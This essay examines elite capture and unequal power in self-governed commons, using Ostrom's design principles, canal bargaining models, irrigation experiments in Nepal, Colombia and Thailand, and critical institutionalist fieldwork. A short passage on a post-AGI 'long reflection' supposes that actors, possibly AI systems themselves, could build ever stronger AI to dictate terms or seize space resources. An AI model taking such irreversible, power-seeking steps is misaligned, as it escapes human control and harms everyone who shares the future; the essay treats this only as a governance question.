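# Elite capture and unequal power in polycentric commons governance, and the prospects for shared restraint after AGI

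## Commons, many centres of authority, and the problem of unequal members

In commons governance, people who share a resource make and enforce the rules for using it. Fishers, herders and irrigating farmers have done this for centuries, often without government direction, and since the 1980s many researchers have tried to explain when they succeed. The best known is Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Her work was largely a response to the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", which had persuaded many officials that users left to themselves would ruin whatever they shared.

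Another objection to self-governance concerns inequality among the users. Some own more land than their neighbours, hold office, or command more force, and if the group has no ruler above it, these people may end up ruling it. The same worry applies to a recent proposal about advanced AI, in which many powerful actors would hold back from irreversible steps without a world government to make them.

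### A shared canal

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and each user leaves less for the others. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives lakes, fishing grounds, forests, irrigation systems and the atmosphere as examples. If a canal brings water from a stream to eight farms, it is hard to stop a farmer on the bank from opening her gate, and the water that soaks into her field does not reach the next farm.

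Ostrom wrote down the temptation to overuse such a resource as a simple payoff. Each farmer has e hours, which she can spend drawing water or working elsewhere at a wage w. If she puts x hours into the canal, she earns

w(e − x) + (x / X) · F(X)

where X is the number of hours all the farmers put in together and F(X) is the value of everything they get out. The first term is her wages. The second is her slice of the common output, in proportion to her share of the effort. F rises at first and then falls, because past some point the top fields waterlog while the bottom ones go dry.

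Suppose, for illustration, that the wage is 2 and F(X) is 20X − X². The eight farmers do best as a group if they put in 9 hours in total, which leaves them 81 better off than if they had all stayed at their wage work. But part of what a farmer gains from an extra hour comes out of her neighbours' shares, so farmers who consider only their own returns keep adding hours until each puts in 2. The total is then 16 hours, and the group's gain over wages is only 32.

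Upkeep creates a different temptation, because silt builds up and somebody has to dig it out. If a day of digging adds two days' wages to the village harvest, shared equally among eight farms, the digger gains only a quarter of a day's wage and does better to stay at home and let the others dig. Economists call this free riding. Ostrom pointed out in *Reformulating the commons*, a paper she presented in 1998, that the same problem affects efforts to solve it, since a farmer benefits from good rules and watchful guards whether or not she helped to supply them. Many real groups have organised such rules and guards, although conventional theory predicts that a group that cannot stop its members from overdrawing water should not be able to do so.

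Ostrom deliberately kept this model as simple as possible by giving all eight farmers the same assets, labour market and position. The payoff above therefore cannot represent the farmer nearest the intake of a real canal, who can take all the water she wants before anyone else gets any, and who may also own the most land or be the headman's cousin.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues first looked for specific rules shared by long-lived commons, but found none because the rules varied too much from place to place. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead proposed eight more general regularities, which she called design principles. The right-hand column below marks the principles that assume ordinary members have some power.

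| Principle | On the canal | What it presumes of ordinary members |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which households may draw water and where the system ends. | – |
| 2. Fit and proportion | Rules suit the local soil and seasons, and a member's water matches her labour or dues. | – |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. | They can take part in making rules. |
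| 4. Monitoring | Guards watch the gates, and the guards are farmers or answer to farmers. | They can hold monitors to account. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little and repeated offences cost more. | They impose the penalties themselves, or can call to account the officials who do. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Disputes go quickly and cheaply to a local forum. | – |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the farmers' right to make their own institutions. | – |
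| 8. Nested layers | Small groups on each branch belong to larger ones along the main canal. | – |

The marked principles seem to matter. For *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) coded 77 cases from the field studies that followed Ostrom's book. Accountable monitoring had the strongest association with success of anything they tested: 27 of 29 successful groups had it, compared with one of nine failures. (The counts are small because many case studies gave no usable information on a given principle.) Participation in rule-making was also associated with success, but less strongly. Twenty of 26 successful groups had it, as did 7 of 23 failures.

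These figures are weaker evidence about inequality than they might appear. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if it reported good long-term environmental management, so a canal that three families ran for their own benefit could count as a success if they kept it in excellent repair. The coding also used the original fieldworkers' accounts to record whether a participatory arrangement was present, but not whose proposals were adopted. Cox and colleagues report that some critics worry the principle of collective choice can exist in form while locally powerful people have taken it over in practice.

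### Many centres of authority

The principle of nested layers leads to the wider idea of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority adjust to one another under some shared rules and none of them rules the rest. Under a single central authority, by contrast, one body makes the rules for the whole resource and everyone below carries them out. On a large polycentric canal, each branch might have its own committee, the branches might send delegates to an assembly that divides the main flow, and a district court might hear the disputes that the assembly cannot settle. The court could overrule the assembly on a point of law but could not tell a branch committee when to clear its ditch.

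Ostrom preferred this arrangement to both central direction and wholly independent local groups. Local groups can try out many rules at once and learn which ones work. But they are poorly placed to settle conflicts with their neighbours, pay for scientific knowledge or manage a resource much larger than themselves, so she wanted larger bodies to overlap with them. In her words, such systems "are not directed by a single center".

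"Many centres of authority" describes how a system is formally organised, and actual power may be distributed differently. When Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the term "polycentric" into the study of American city government in 1961, they defined the centres as formally independent and left observation to establish whether they were independent in practice. If one landowner's relatives sit on every branch committee of a canal, the canal still has many centres on paper, but they may not act independently.

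### Elite control and elite capture

An elite, in this literature, is a person or group whose wealth, office, status or force gives them more influence over shared rules than other members have. Elites exist nearly everywhere. The World Bank's *CDD and Elite Capture* (2008), a note on community-driven development (aid projects in which villagers choose and manage the works), assumes that they dominate local decisions. It adds that they also do so in established democracies, where open and accountable institutions often, though not always, keep their decisions in line with constituents' wishes. How elites use their position therefore matters more than whether they exist. Elite control means that elites run the decision process, whoever benefits, while elite capture means that they use their influence to take benefits meant for the whole group.

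Lucas (2016), in *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra*, found one example each of elite capture and elite control. He adapts the two terms from earlier work by Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard, and uses "control" only for cases where people outside the elite also benefit.

In the village of Ladang Palembang, members of the local elite controlled a piped water scheme that benefited most lowlanders. Two brothers-in-law of the village head built and ran it with money from a national development programme. It served 92 of the 114 lowland households for a flat monthly fee of 5,000 rupiah, about 40 US cents. Anyone three months behind on payments was to be cut off, and the treasurer insisted that the rule also applied to the village secretary, who was two months behind at the time. The brother-in-law in charge of construction refused to pay the village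 head a 5 per cent kickback.

The three upland hamlets got no water. Their people, who belong to a different ethnic group from the lowlanders, said nobody had invited them to the meetings. The project's facilitator said too few of them had come to one to make a quorum. The village head let it be known that he would not sign off on the next year's plan if the honest brother-in-law led the work again, and the brother-in-law resigned in the middle of a public meeting. Another brother-in-law took over and paid the 5 per cent.

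Elite capture took a plainer form in Bandar Agung, the other village. The headman took 20 per cent of project budgets and charged villagers 15,000 rupiah for a monthly ration of 15 kilograms of rice that the state meant to be free. Two of the poorest families could not pay and went without, and villagers told Lucas that 175 kilograms of undistributed rice was later sold.

Lucas studied only two villages, so his work cannot show how common either pattern is, but it does show how close the two can be. In Ladang Palembang, the same family was responsible for the good management and, a year later, for the kickback, and ordinary households had no evident way to keep the first man in the job.

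### Unequal shares, unequal say, and rule by the strongest

People who complain that a commons is unequal may mean any of several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Inequality among members may mean that some get more of the resource than others. This alone can be compatible with self-government. Cox and colleagues report that in the irrigation communities of the Taos Valley in New Mexico, members owe labour and dues in proportion to the land they own, and receive water in the same proportion when it is plentiful. When water runs short, the rule changes so that each member has enough to survive. These rules give small owners reason to accept smaller shares in good years.

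Or they may mean unequal say over the rules. In *Reformulating the commons* Ostrom gave a compact account of how this works. Take a proposal for new rules. Each user i compares the benefits she expects under the new rules with those she gets under the old, and the difference is D. She then sets D against three costs: the effort of agreeing on the rules (C1), the short-term cost of changing how she uses the resource (C2), and the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep (C3). She favours the change if

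D > C1 + C2 + C3

Her support may make no difference, though. Every group has some way of deciding, such as unanimity, majority vote, or the decision of a ruling elite or one person. Each sets a minimum coalition, K, whose members must all benefit before the change can happen. Under unanimity, K is everyone. Under an elite, it may be five households, and those five can impose rules that make the rest worse off. They can also block a change that would benefit the village as a whole but leave them worse off. Ostrom noted that a coalition that has to pay for enforcement itself has a reason for moderation, because it saves money by giving the others rules they can live with. That reason weakens if an outside authority does the enforcing.

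Rule by the strongest goes further than unequal shares or unequal say. It exists when one party can change, ignore or quit the common rules at will and the others cannot stop it. A few households with most of the votes may still be unable to break the rules they voted for. Consider a landowner at the head of the canal. Shares are unequal if she receives twice as much water as anyone else under a rule that binds her too. She has unequal say if the assembly weights votes by acreage and she usually wins. She rules if she can shut the main gate whenever she likes and neither her neighbours nor the district court can make her open it.

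For this test, quitting means leaving the rules while continuing to take the water, since anyone can leave a canal by selling their land. An elected canal master who sets the rules alone does not pass the test if the farmers can dismiss him. A strong party can pass without ever using its power. A landowner who could close the gate but never does, out of decency or habit, still passes, because her neighbours' water depends on her choice. A canal ruled by its strongest member can therefore have equal shares for as long as they suit her.

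Whether the others can stop a powerful member can also depend on who counts among "the others". Within Bandar Agung, the headman was close to unstoppable. Lucas found that the village's development forum did not function and that members of the elite outside the headman's circle felt as powerless as everyone else. But the district head had extended the headman's term of office and could presumably have refused, so the headman's patrons could stop him even though the villagers could not.

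### The long reflection

The same distinctions apply to a proposal about the far future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should at some point enter a "long reflection", a period in which it puts off irreversible choices while it works out what it values. They argue that people have been badly wrong about morality before and probably still are about some of it. If people settle the future permanently while they are still mistaken, no one will be able to correct the mistake later.

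Many discussions place this period after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. By then some actors, whether states, companies or AI systems themselves, might be able to take irreversible steps. One might build ever stronger AI until it could dictate terms to everybody else. Another might claim the resources of space before the rest had agreed on how to divide them. Whoever did either first could gain hugely, so a long reflection needs restraint from every actor able to take such steps, for as long as the reflection lasts. As on the canal, an actor who holds back gives up a private gain for a benefit that everyone shares.

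Proposals for holding such actors to their restraint range from agreements among states to a single enforcer with a worldwide monopoly on decisive force. A single enforcer would meet the test for rule by the strongest almost by definition, which is much of the appeal of an arrangement with many centres. But those centres would be very unequal, and restraint has no obvious measure. It might forbid training a stronger system, or only using one. A survey probe sent to an asteroid might or might not count as a claim. An actor well ahead of the others would have good reason to favour a definition that preserved its lead, and might have the power to impose it. Without a central authority, it is unclear who would decide what restraint means.

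## The case that unequal parties can govern themselves

Ostrom worked out her answer to the problem of unequal members with Roy Gardner, an economist at Indiana University. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) took it as established that users of a commons often make rules that work, and asked when users who differ greatly from one another can still do so. Their answer starts with farmers who share a water source. Farmers close to the source, called head-enders, take water first, and those farther away, called tail-enders, get what is left.

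### Why the head of the canal needs the tail

The argument depends on the stronger parties needing help with upkeep. The SES Library's *Char Hazar Charhajar Irrigation System* describes how farmers at Char Hazar, in Nepal's Tanahu district, divert a stream with a brush dam that they have to repair every year. The dam feeds a main canal and seven branches. The farmers nearest the dam could take most of the water in any given week, but they would have trouble maintaining the whole system alone.

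Each side has something the other wants. *Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) describes how head-enders gain by keeping water when it is scarce, while tail-enders who receive none have no reason to turn out for repairs. Ostrom and Gardner modelled how much each group chooses to put into upkeep, and showed how bargaining can benefit both.

This argument is strong because it requires so little of the people involved. The tail-enders don't need a vote or a sympathetic court, because they can stay home on repair day. The head-enders can be entirely selfish, as long as they think ahead to next season.

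### A worked bargain

In this made-up example, one head-ender and one tail-ender share a canal. If both work on it, it carries water worth 12 and the work costs each of them 2, which leaves a net 8 to divide. Without an agreement, the head-ender can keep a poorer canal going by herself and net 5, while the tail-ender gets 0. These are their fallback payoffs.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind in 1950. The parties settle on the division that makes the product of their gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. If h is the head-ender's payoff, they maximise

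(h − 5) · (8 − h − 0)

which gives h = 6.5 and leaves the tail-ender with 1.5. Because the two can divide the value in any way they like, this comes to the same thing as giving each party the fallback payoff and halving the gain of 3. In terms of water, the head-ender takes 8.5 of the 12 and the tail-ender takes 3.5, and each then subtracts 2 for labour. The split is very unequal, but the tail-ender still gets something from a neighbour who could have cut him off.

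Now suppose an aid agency builds a concrete intake that makes the yearly labour unnecessary. Shared water is still worth 12. The head-ender could get 11 alone, so agreement adds only 1, and splitting that gain equally gives the head-ender 11.5 and the tail-ender 0.5. Net of labour, the canal yields 50% more than before, but the tail-ender's payoff falls by two thirds.

With a fallback of 0, the tail-ender's payoff is always

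(V − d) / 2

where V is the net value of the agreement and d is what the head-ender can get alone. The intake raised V by 4 but raised d by 6. An improvement to the canal helps the tail-ender only if it adds more to what the two can do together than to what the head-ender can do by herself. If the same intake had left her able to get only 8 alone, he would have ended up with 2 and been glad of the concrete.

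Who pays for the intake also matters. Suppose it costs 4 a year and the head-ender cannot raise that much by herself. She now needs the tail-ender's money, as she previously needed his labour, so her fallback stays at 5. The agreement is worth 8, and the tail-ender again gets 1.5.

Nash's solution assumes that both parties keep the bargain, which is doubtful on a canal, because the head-ender can always open her gate out of turn. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2025), in *Cooperation and asymmetries in common-pool resources*, worked out when neither side gains by breaking the bargain. In her model, the parties can sustain equal shares of water and full upkeep if the head-ender's capacity to take water is moderate and maintenance is costly. She regards both conditions as typical of traditional irrigation. Where they do not hold, allotting the head-ender more than an equal share can improve her incentives.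 On this account, an old canal's simple technology helps protect its weaker users. A bigger pump raises the head-ender's capacity and a concrete dam cuts the cost of maintenance, so either could undo an equal arrangement that had held for generations.

### Concrete intakes in Nepal

Ostrom and Gardner present their argument alongside a study of irrigation institutions in Nepal. In one of the systems they described, the richer farmers were at the tail end of the canal. *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson 2002), a review of research on inequality and irrigation, notes that this system was in better repair than those with poorer tail-enders. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect from the bargaining argument, because rich tail-enders have more at stake in a working canal and more to offer or withhold.

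The political scientist Wai Fung Lam later analysed a much larger set of Nepali systems, and Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report his results. His main data covered 127 systems, of which farmers managed 104 and a government department managed the rest. The average system had 585 users on 399 hectares. Systems with modern headworks, the permanent structures that divert water from a river into a canal, did worse on every measure Lam used, including the delivery of water to the tail and the number of crops farmers grew there. He attributed this to the stronger bargaining position that headworks give head-enders.

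Lam's sample was not random, and the association could have other explanations. Agencies may build headworks where a river is hard to manage, or where farmers already cooperate badly. In the illustration above, total value rises after a concrete intake is built, but Lam found worse performance overall. One possible reason is that farmers must still clear silt from the kilometres of ditch below the intake, and tail-enders who expect little water may stop helping.

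Evidence from the Philippines makes part of this story more credible. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe a study by Fujita and colleagues of 46 irrigation systems that the government had handed over to their users. Fujita's team measured the gap in water supply between the head and tail of each system before the transfer, and how well the system performed afterward. Systems with larger gaps performed worse. Poor management by the new users cannot have caused the gaps, because they existed before the transfer.

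### Stationary bandits

Real canals differ in soil, history, caste and much else, so field data alone cannot show that the threat to withdraw labour restrains the head-enders. Experimenters have therefore simulated small canals on paper and randomly assigned people to positions along them.

Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, played such a game with 160 people in 32 groups of five. Villagers made up 24 of the groups, from three villages in Colombia and three in Thailand, and students in Bogotá and Bangkok made up the other eight. In each round every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into the canal. The total determined how much water it carried. Ten tokens or fewer produced none, and beyond that the supply rose in steps:

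| Units of water | Fewest tokens the group had to put in |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 21 |
| 60 | 26 |
| 75 | 31 |
| 85 | 36 |
| 95 | 41 |
| 100 | 46 |

Then player A took as much water as he liked, B took what she liked from the remainder, and so on down to E. A unit of water was worth as much as a token the player had kept. Players could not talk or see one another's individual choices, although anyone downstream could work out roughly what those above had taken.

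If everyone is selfish and expects the others to be selfish, nobody invests. Player A would take all the water, so B to E have no reason to invest, and A's own 10 tokens are too few to produce any. The group then earns 50 tokens a round, when it could earn 104 with full cooperation. Over the first ten rounds, players earned an average of 14.40 tokens a round, or 72 per group, which is about two fifths of the way from the selfish outcome to the best one.

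The upstream players took much more than those downstream, and Player E on average put more into the canal than he got out. Yet the upstream players usually left enough for the others to keep investing. Janssen and colleagues called them "stationary bandits", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. A roving bandit steals everything and moves on, but one who settles and rules a territory does better to take a regular share, because people who expect to keep something go on producing.

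Downstream players did respond to greed. The group invested an average of 22.55 tokens in the round after A took a fifth of the water or less, and 17.71 after A took half or more. Because the schedule has steps, an investment of 22.55 tokens would yield 40 units and one of 17.71 would yield 20.

On a rough calculation, A still did slightly better by being greedy, even after the others retaliated, because half of 20 units is 10 and a fifth of 40 is 8. A share between a fifth and a half would presumably have given A even more. The threat of withdrawn labour kept A from taking everything, but did not bring A close to an equal share.

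After ten rounds the groups voted on a new rule. Twenty-two chose to rotate the order of access, seven chose a quota of a fifth each with occasional inspections, and three chose a random order. The new rules made earnings more equal across the original positions, but average earnings fell to 13.32. Rotation caused most of the fall. Players whose turn it was to go first took most of the water, and players near the back of the line invested little until their own turn came.

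Groups appear to have retaliated more strongly under the quota, plausibly because a quota makes taking a large share an offence. They invested 26.9 tokens after A had taken a fifth or less and 14.8 after A had taken half or more. These figures may be unreliable, since they are based on 108 observations and seven groups playing ten rounds could have produced only 70.

Other experiments have found much the same pattern. *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compared laboratory games at Arizona State University with the village games. In both, the downstream players revolted if the head-ender's share became very large. In *Irrigation experiments in the lab* (Baggio, Rollins and colleagues, 2015), 16 groups of students played 15 rounds each, with rainfall that sometimes rose or fell by 60 per cent. Upstream players' behaviour affected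 the outcome far more than the weather did. So the weaker players' cooperation depended mostly on how the stronger ones had treated them.

A more recent experiment is less encouraging. *From position to payoff*, a preliminary draft by Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026), reports 30 rounds of an irrigation game with 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh. Each step further back in the order of access lowered a farmer's earnings by about 1.98 tokens. If that effect is the same at every step, the last of five farmers earned about 8 tokens fewer than the first. Quotas based on crop needs ended over-extraction but still left the farmers downstream short of water. The farmers also barely changed how much they took in response to what others had done, which fits poorly with retaliation, although in Janssen's games players retaliated through investment. Because the farmers in Bangladesh could neither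 talk nor choose their rules, the results are better evidence of how much a bad position lowers earnings than of what farmers can do when they govern themselves.

In all these games the strong need the weak, which limits what the results can show. In the village game, player A cannot produce any water without the others. Anderies and colleagues, who ran a version in which players could chat before each round, explain that they deliberately scaled the payoffs so that no one person could build a working system alone. The experiments therefore did not test the concrete intake. Player A also had no means of punishing anyone and only one of five votes when the group chose a new rule, so A was much weaker than a landlord who farms at the head of a canal.

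### The large member who pays for everyone

Olson made an earlier and more hopeful argument about inequality in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A group is more likely to get something that benefits all its members if one of them has a very large interest in it. Suppose that repairing a dam costs 10 and brings the village 40, divided according to land. With eight equal farms, each owner gains 5, so nobody will repair the dam alone. If one owner has 30 per cent of the land, she gains 12 and will pay for the whole repair herself, while the other seven get water worth 28 for nothing.

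Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson give conditions under which this is likely. One is that the benefit of the work is proportional to wealth. In the village of Pul Eliya in colonial Ceylon, each farmer cleaned the stretch of canal that ran through his own land, so a large owner had a reason to clean a long stretch whatever his neighbours did. Another is a large initial expense. A half-built dam irrigates nothing, and a rich household may be the only one able to finish it. Historical work on India, China and Japan credits local elites with much of the early organisation of irrigation.

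Olson's argument and Ostrom and Gardner's both support self-governance by unequal groups, but they conflict when one member can afford to repair the dam alone. She has a high fallback payoff, so the bargain worked out above leaves little for her neighbours. They are sure to benefit from the repair only if she cannot keep the water from them afterwards. In Olson's examples, such as national defence, the benefit usually reaches everyone by its nature, but a large owner on a canal may also own a gate that lets her cut off her neighbours' water.

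Economic theory does not settle which effect is larger, so Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson turned to studies that compared many irrigation systems at once.

| Where | What researchers compared | How inequality of income or wealth was related to results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 countries | 27 case studies with usable information on incomes | Good upkeep and rule-keeping in 17% of systems with high inequality, 75% with moderate and 89% with low |
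| Nepal | 127 systems | More inequality went with poorer water delivery and productivity, with no clear difference in physical condition |
| Tamil Nadu, India | 48 systems | More inequality went with worse canal upkeep |
| Guanajuato, Mexico | 54 systems | On balance more inequality went with worse upkeep, because unequal groups tended to choose water rules that did badly |
| Northern Pakistan | 123 infrastructure projects, some of them irrigation | Upkeep was worst at middling levels of inequality |

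The two reviewers concluded that inequality usually harms cooperation among irrigators or makes no difference, and that Olson's effect is not the dominant one. Pakistan is the main exception, since very unequal communities there maintained their projects better than moderately unequal ones. The reviewers' own model suggests one reason why moderate inequality can be harmful. Users below some level of wealth have too little at stake to conserve the resource, whatever the others do, and more users fall below that level as inequality grows. A single owner has enough at stake to make up for them only when inequality is extreme.

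Conflicts over water in Tamil Nadu followed a related pattern and were rare in both the most equal and the most unequal villages. The lack of conflict in the most unequal villages is hard to see as a good sign, because farmers who depend on one landowner for land and credit may not dare to quarrel with him.

The same studies' findings about rules are better evidence for the Ostroms' side. In Tamil Nadu, unequal villages were more likely than equal ones to divide maintenance work in proportion to land, as the Taos irrigators do, and villages with such rules tended to have better maintenance. Farmers followed rules best where they believed everyone had helped make them. The village elite also broke rules less often when it had written them itself, which is less reassuring. In a separate study of 18 Nepali villages, George Varughese and Elinor Ostrom found that differences in wealth were only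 modestly associated with less joint work in the forests. Many groups had coped with their differences by creating kinds of membership with different rights and duties.

All of these results call for caution because samples of self-governed canals include only survivors. As Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out, a community that cannot organise at all leaves no system for a researcher to visit. Nor does good upkeep show whom a canal serves, as with the cases that Cox and colleagues coded. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson also doubt that results from peasant irrigation carry over to global commons. They suggest that a few disproportionately powerful members might improve the prospects for cooperation in an international climate agreement.

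### What many centres are supposed to add

The tail-enders' protection lasts only as long as somebody needs their labour. Vincent Ostrom's theory of polycentric order offers other protections, which could in principle help people who have nothing to withhold. He and his wife, Elinor, founded the Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis in Bloomington, Indiana, and their students and colleagues developed the theory over several decades. McGinnis (2014), a former director of the Workshop, introduces fifty chapters of that work. Bloomington writers claim that polycentric order checks the powerful in four main ways.

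Exit is the simplest of them. Charles Tiebout, who wrote the 1961 article on city government with Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren, had argued in 1956 that households choose among towns as shoppers choose among stores. A town that serves its residents badly loses them and their taxes. Elinor Ostrom applied a similar idea to the commons in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. She acknowledged that a local leader or elite will dominate some self-organised groups and change the rules only to its own advantage. She called this local tyranny and expected it to be worse where users find it harder to leave.

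Exit can protect the weak only if they have somewhere to go and the elite lose something when they leave. A farmer, for example, cannot take his field with him. The strong also often have better exits. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson cite research from Mali and Mauritania, where owners of large herds, many of them absentees, took much less interest than small herders in local arrangements to prevent overgrazing. An owner who can move his cattle elsewhere has less to fear from his neighbours' anger, so his ability to leave works against the weaker herders whom exit was meant to protect.

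Overlap means that several bodies have some authority over the same people and places. If a landowner controls the canal committee, his neighbours can take their complaint to the district council or the irrigation department. In *The Political Theory of a Compound Republic* (1971), Vincent Ostrom drew on the expectation in *The Federalist* that rival governments within one country would keep each other in check. This assumes that the bodies are rivals in practice, with separate sources of money and support, and that poor farmers have the time and knowledge to try several offices. A rich farmer usually has more of both, and can look for a body that will give him the answer he wants.

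An appeal goes to a court or a larger government with power to correct the smaller one. This was Elinor Ostrom's main remedy for local tyranny, because she thought larger governments were responsible for protecting the rights of all citizens. An appeal requires judges whom the local elite has not bought, someone to carry out their orders, and plaintiffs who can sue without losing their livelihoods. In Bandar Agung, the Sumatran village where the headman sold the free rice, an appeal to the district head would have gone to the man who had extended the headman's term.

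Appealing to a higher government can also recreate the problem at that level, because a government strong enough to overrule every local elite might itself be impossible to restrain. Vincent Ostrom's answer was to give no office final authority. In the polycentric system he described in 1972, no office has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and those who make and enforce the law are subject to it themselves.

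That answer relies on the fourth check, a set of higher rules that binds every centre. It assumes that the strongest centre will obey a rule it could safely break, or that the others together can make it obey. In their 2012 restatement of the theory, Paul Dragos Aligica and Vlad Tarko included an overarching system of rules in their definition of "polycentric". The definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. If a system stops being polycentric once its strongest member ignores the common rules, then polycentric systems restrain the strong by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to select systems by their formal structure, before knowing who obeys whom, and then see whether the strongest member keeps the rules when it would gain by breaking them.

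## The case that self-governance entrenches local elites

Many of Ostrom's critics think powerful members seldom have reason to break the common rules, because the people who already had authority in a village usually shape its new rules as well. Frances Cleaver, who has studied village water in Zimbabwe and Tanzania, groups these critics into a school she calls critical institutionalism. It explains commons institutions by their history, their place in everyday life and the unequal power of the people who use them. *Furthering critical institutionalism* (Cleaver and de Koning, 2015) says the school criticizes Ostrom but also draws on her work, and that some of the scholars it counts as members might not accept the label.

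*Capturing Critical Institutionalism* (Hall, Cleaver and colleagues, 2014) groups critical institutionalists' objections to mainstream work by theme. They object that mainstream writers treat the users of a resource as one homogeneous community, avoid politics, and oversimplify social life. In Ostrom's account of rule change, for example, each user weighs the benefits of a new rule against its costs. Cleaver and de Koning reply that a villager may also comply to avoid the distress of a quarrel, or resist out of anger, and that she follows many customs without thinking about them.

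### How new rules inherit old authority

Suppose an aid project asks a village to set up a committee for a new canal. The villagers need a chairman, a place to meet, and ways to collect dues and deal with people who don't pay. They will probably borrow some of this from existing customs. They may meet where the elders already meet, ask a respected landowner to be chairman, and let people speak in the order they would at a funeral.

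Cleaver calls this institutional bricolage, the piecing together of new arrangements from existing rules, habits and relations of authority. *Bricoleur* is French for a handyman who uses whatever materials he has. Those materials limit what he can make. In Jessica de Koning's example, he might make a lampshade from an umbrella stand but never a space shuttle. Much bricolage is useful. In one village, a women's savings group also collected the water tariff, which presumably avoided the need to run a second body.

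The committee then needs people to accept it, and they are more likely to do so if it resembles something they know. Cleaver draws here on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that people come to see an institution as natural when it matches their ideas about the proper order of society, nature or the spirit world. Appeals to tradition help, even if the tradition is a recent invention.

But familiar authority is usually unequal. A landowner who chairs a meeting still has power over the tenants and debtors in the room, and where custom has elders speak first, younger people speak last, if at all. *Understanding process, power, and meaning in adaptive governance* (Cleaver and Whaley, 2018) cites research on flooding in Accra, Ghana, where people drew on local culture to give their new arrangements authority and so strengthened the chiefs. In Papua New Guinea, a community accepted an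 ecotourism project for the income. According to Cleaver and de Koning, people there also used it to re-establish traditional power relations and secure access to gold mining.

Nobody has to use force if the exclusion follows lines that everyone already takes for granted. The critics often explain this with the political theorist Steven Lukes's distinction between three forms of power. A powerful person can win an open argument, keep a matter off the agenda, or benefit from beliefs that shape what others want, so that they never think of raising the matter. This third form would explain why, as Cleaver and Whaley note, disadvantaged people do not necessarily see unequal arrangements as unfair.

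In Cleaver's research on a village water supply in Zimbabwe, women related to the dominant family could negotiate flexibility in the rules. A poor woman quickly paid fees she could not afford so that she would keep her access to water and her reputation. This is good evidence that the rules are more flexible for well-connected people, but weaker evidence for Lukes's third form of power, because the poor woman had ordinary reasons to pay.

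Equipment can also determine who is in charge without any discussion. Cleaver and de Koning note that any farmer can divert an earth canal with a bank of mud, while a concrete-lined canal needs a gate and probably a gatekeeper with official standing. In the earlier bargaining example, concrete hurt the tail-ender by making his labour unnecessary. A gate can hurt him even if the canal still needs his labour, because control of the water passes from anyone with a spade to whoever holds the key. Members of one farmer-run system in north-west Morocco who wanted to preserve social harmony proposed new technology instead of discussing their conflicts openly. They avoided a quarrel, but the equipment still made some people's choices possible and ruled out others.

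### What the word "community" hides

A related criticism came from political ecology, the study of how political and economic power determines who gains access to nature and who bears the costs. In *Enchantment and Disenchantment* (1999), Arun Agrawal and Clark Gibson argued that conservation programmes had come to treat a community as a small place with a uniform population and shared norms, but class, caste and gender divide most villages. A programme that hands a forest to "the community" therefore has to hand it to particular people, and the obvious candidates are those who already speak for the village. Agrawal and Gibson advised researchers to study the various actors, how they deal with one another and the institutions they use, which is fairly close to Ostrom's own programme. They did not conclude that villagers should lose their forests.

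Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso made a second argument in *A Theory of Access* (2003). They defined property as the right to benefit from something and access as the ability to benefit from it. That ability can depend on capital, technology, labour, knowledge, markets, social identity and connections to people in authority. A farmer may have an undisputed right to a tenth of a canal's water but get little from it if he cannot borrow for seed, or if the only trader who buys rice is the brother of a farmer at the head of the canal. An assembly could therefore share the water equally and still leave incomes about as unequal as before.

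The argument also concerns who gets blamed for environmental damage. Haller's *Towards a new institutional political ecology* describes how political ecologists trace overuse to land users' lack of power. Herders who cannot move their animals to other pasture wear out the pasture they have. Officials then blame them for degrading it, though wealthy landowners who overexploit resources have tended to escape blame.

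Bina Agarwal, an economist, examined exclusion inside community groups in *Participatory Exclusions, Community Forestry, and Gender* (2001), which dealt mainly with India and Nepal. She distinguished several levels of participation:

| Level | What the member does |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Belongs to the group |
| Passive | Hears about decisions afterwards, or attends and listens |
| Consultative | Gives an opinion when someone asks, with no assurance that it will count |
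| Activity-specific | Carries out particular tasks |
| Active | Offers opinions or takes initiatives without waiting for an invitation |
| Interactive | Has a voice and real influence over decisions |

Women could lose their say at every stage. Many groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man. Where women were allowed to join, meetings might clash with their housework, or custom might discourage them from coming. Those who came often said little in front of senior men, who could ignore the women who did speak. Women also collected much of the firewood, so if a committee of men closed a forest to let it regrow, women had to walk farther for fuel or break a rule they had not helped to make.

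The coding Cox and colleagues used might not reveal any of this, because a village can have a participatory assembly in which half the adults never participate above the level in the second row of Agarwal's table.

### Herders and farmers in Usangu

The Usangu plains, in the catchment of Tanzania's Great Ruaha River, are an important test for the school because several of its members have worked there and reached different conclusions. Farmers irrigate, herders graze cattle and others live partly by fishing. *Institutional Bricolage, Conflict and Cooperation in Usangu, Tanzania* (Cleaver, 2001) used the area to challenge Ostrom's design principles and explore bricolage as an alternative.

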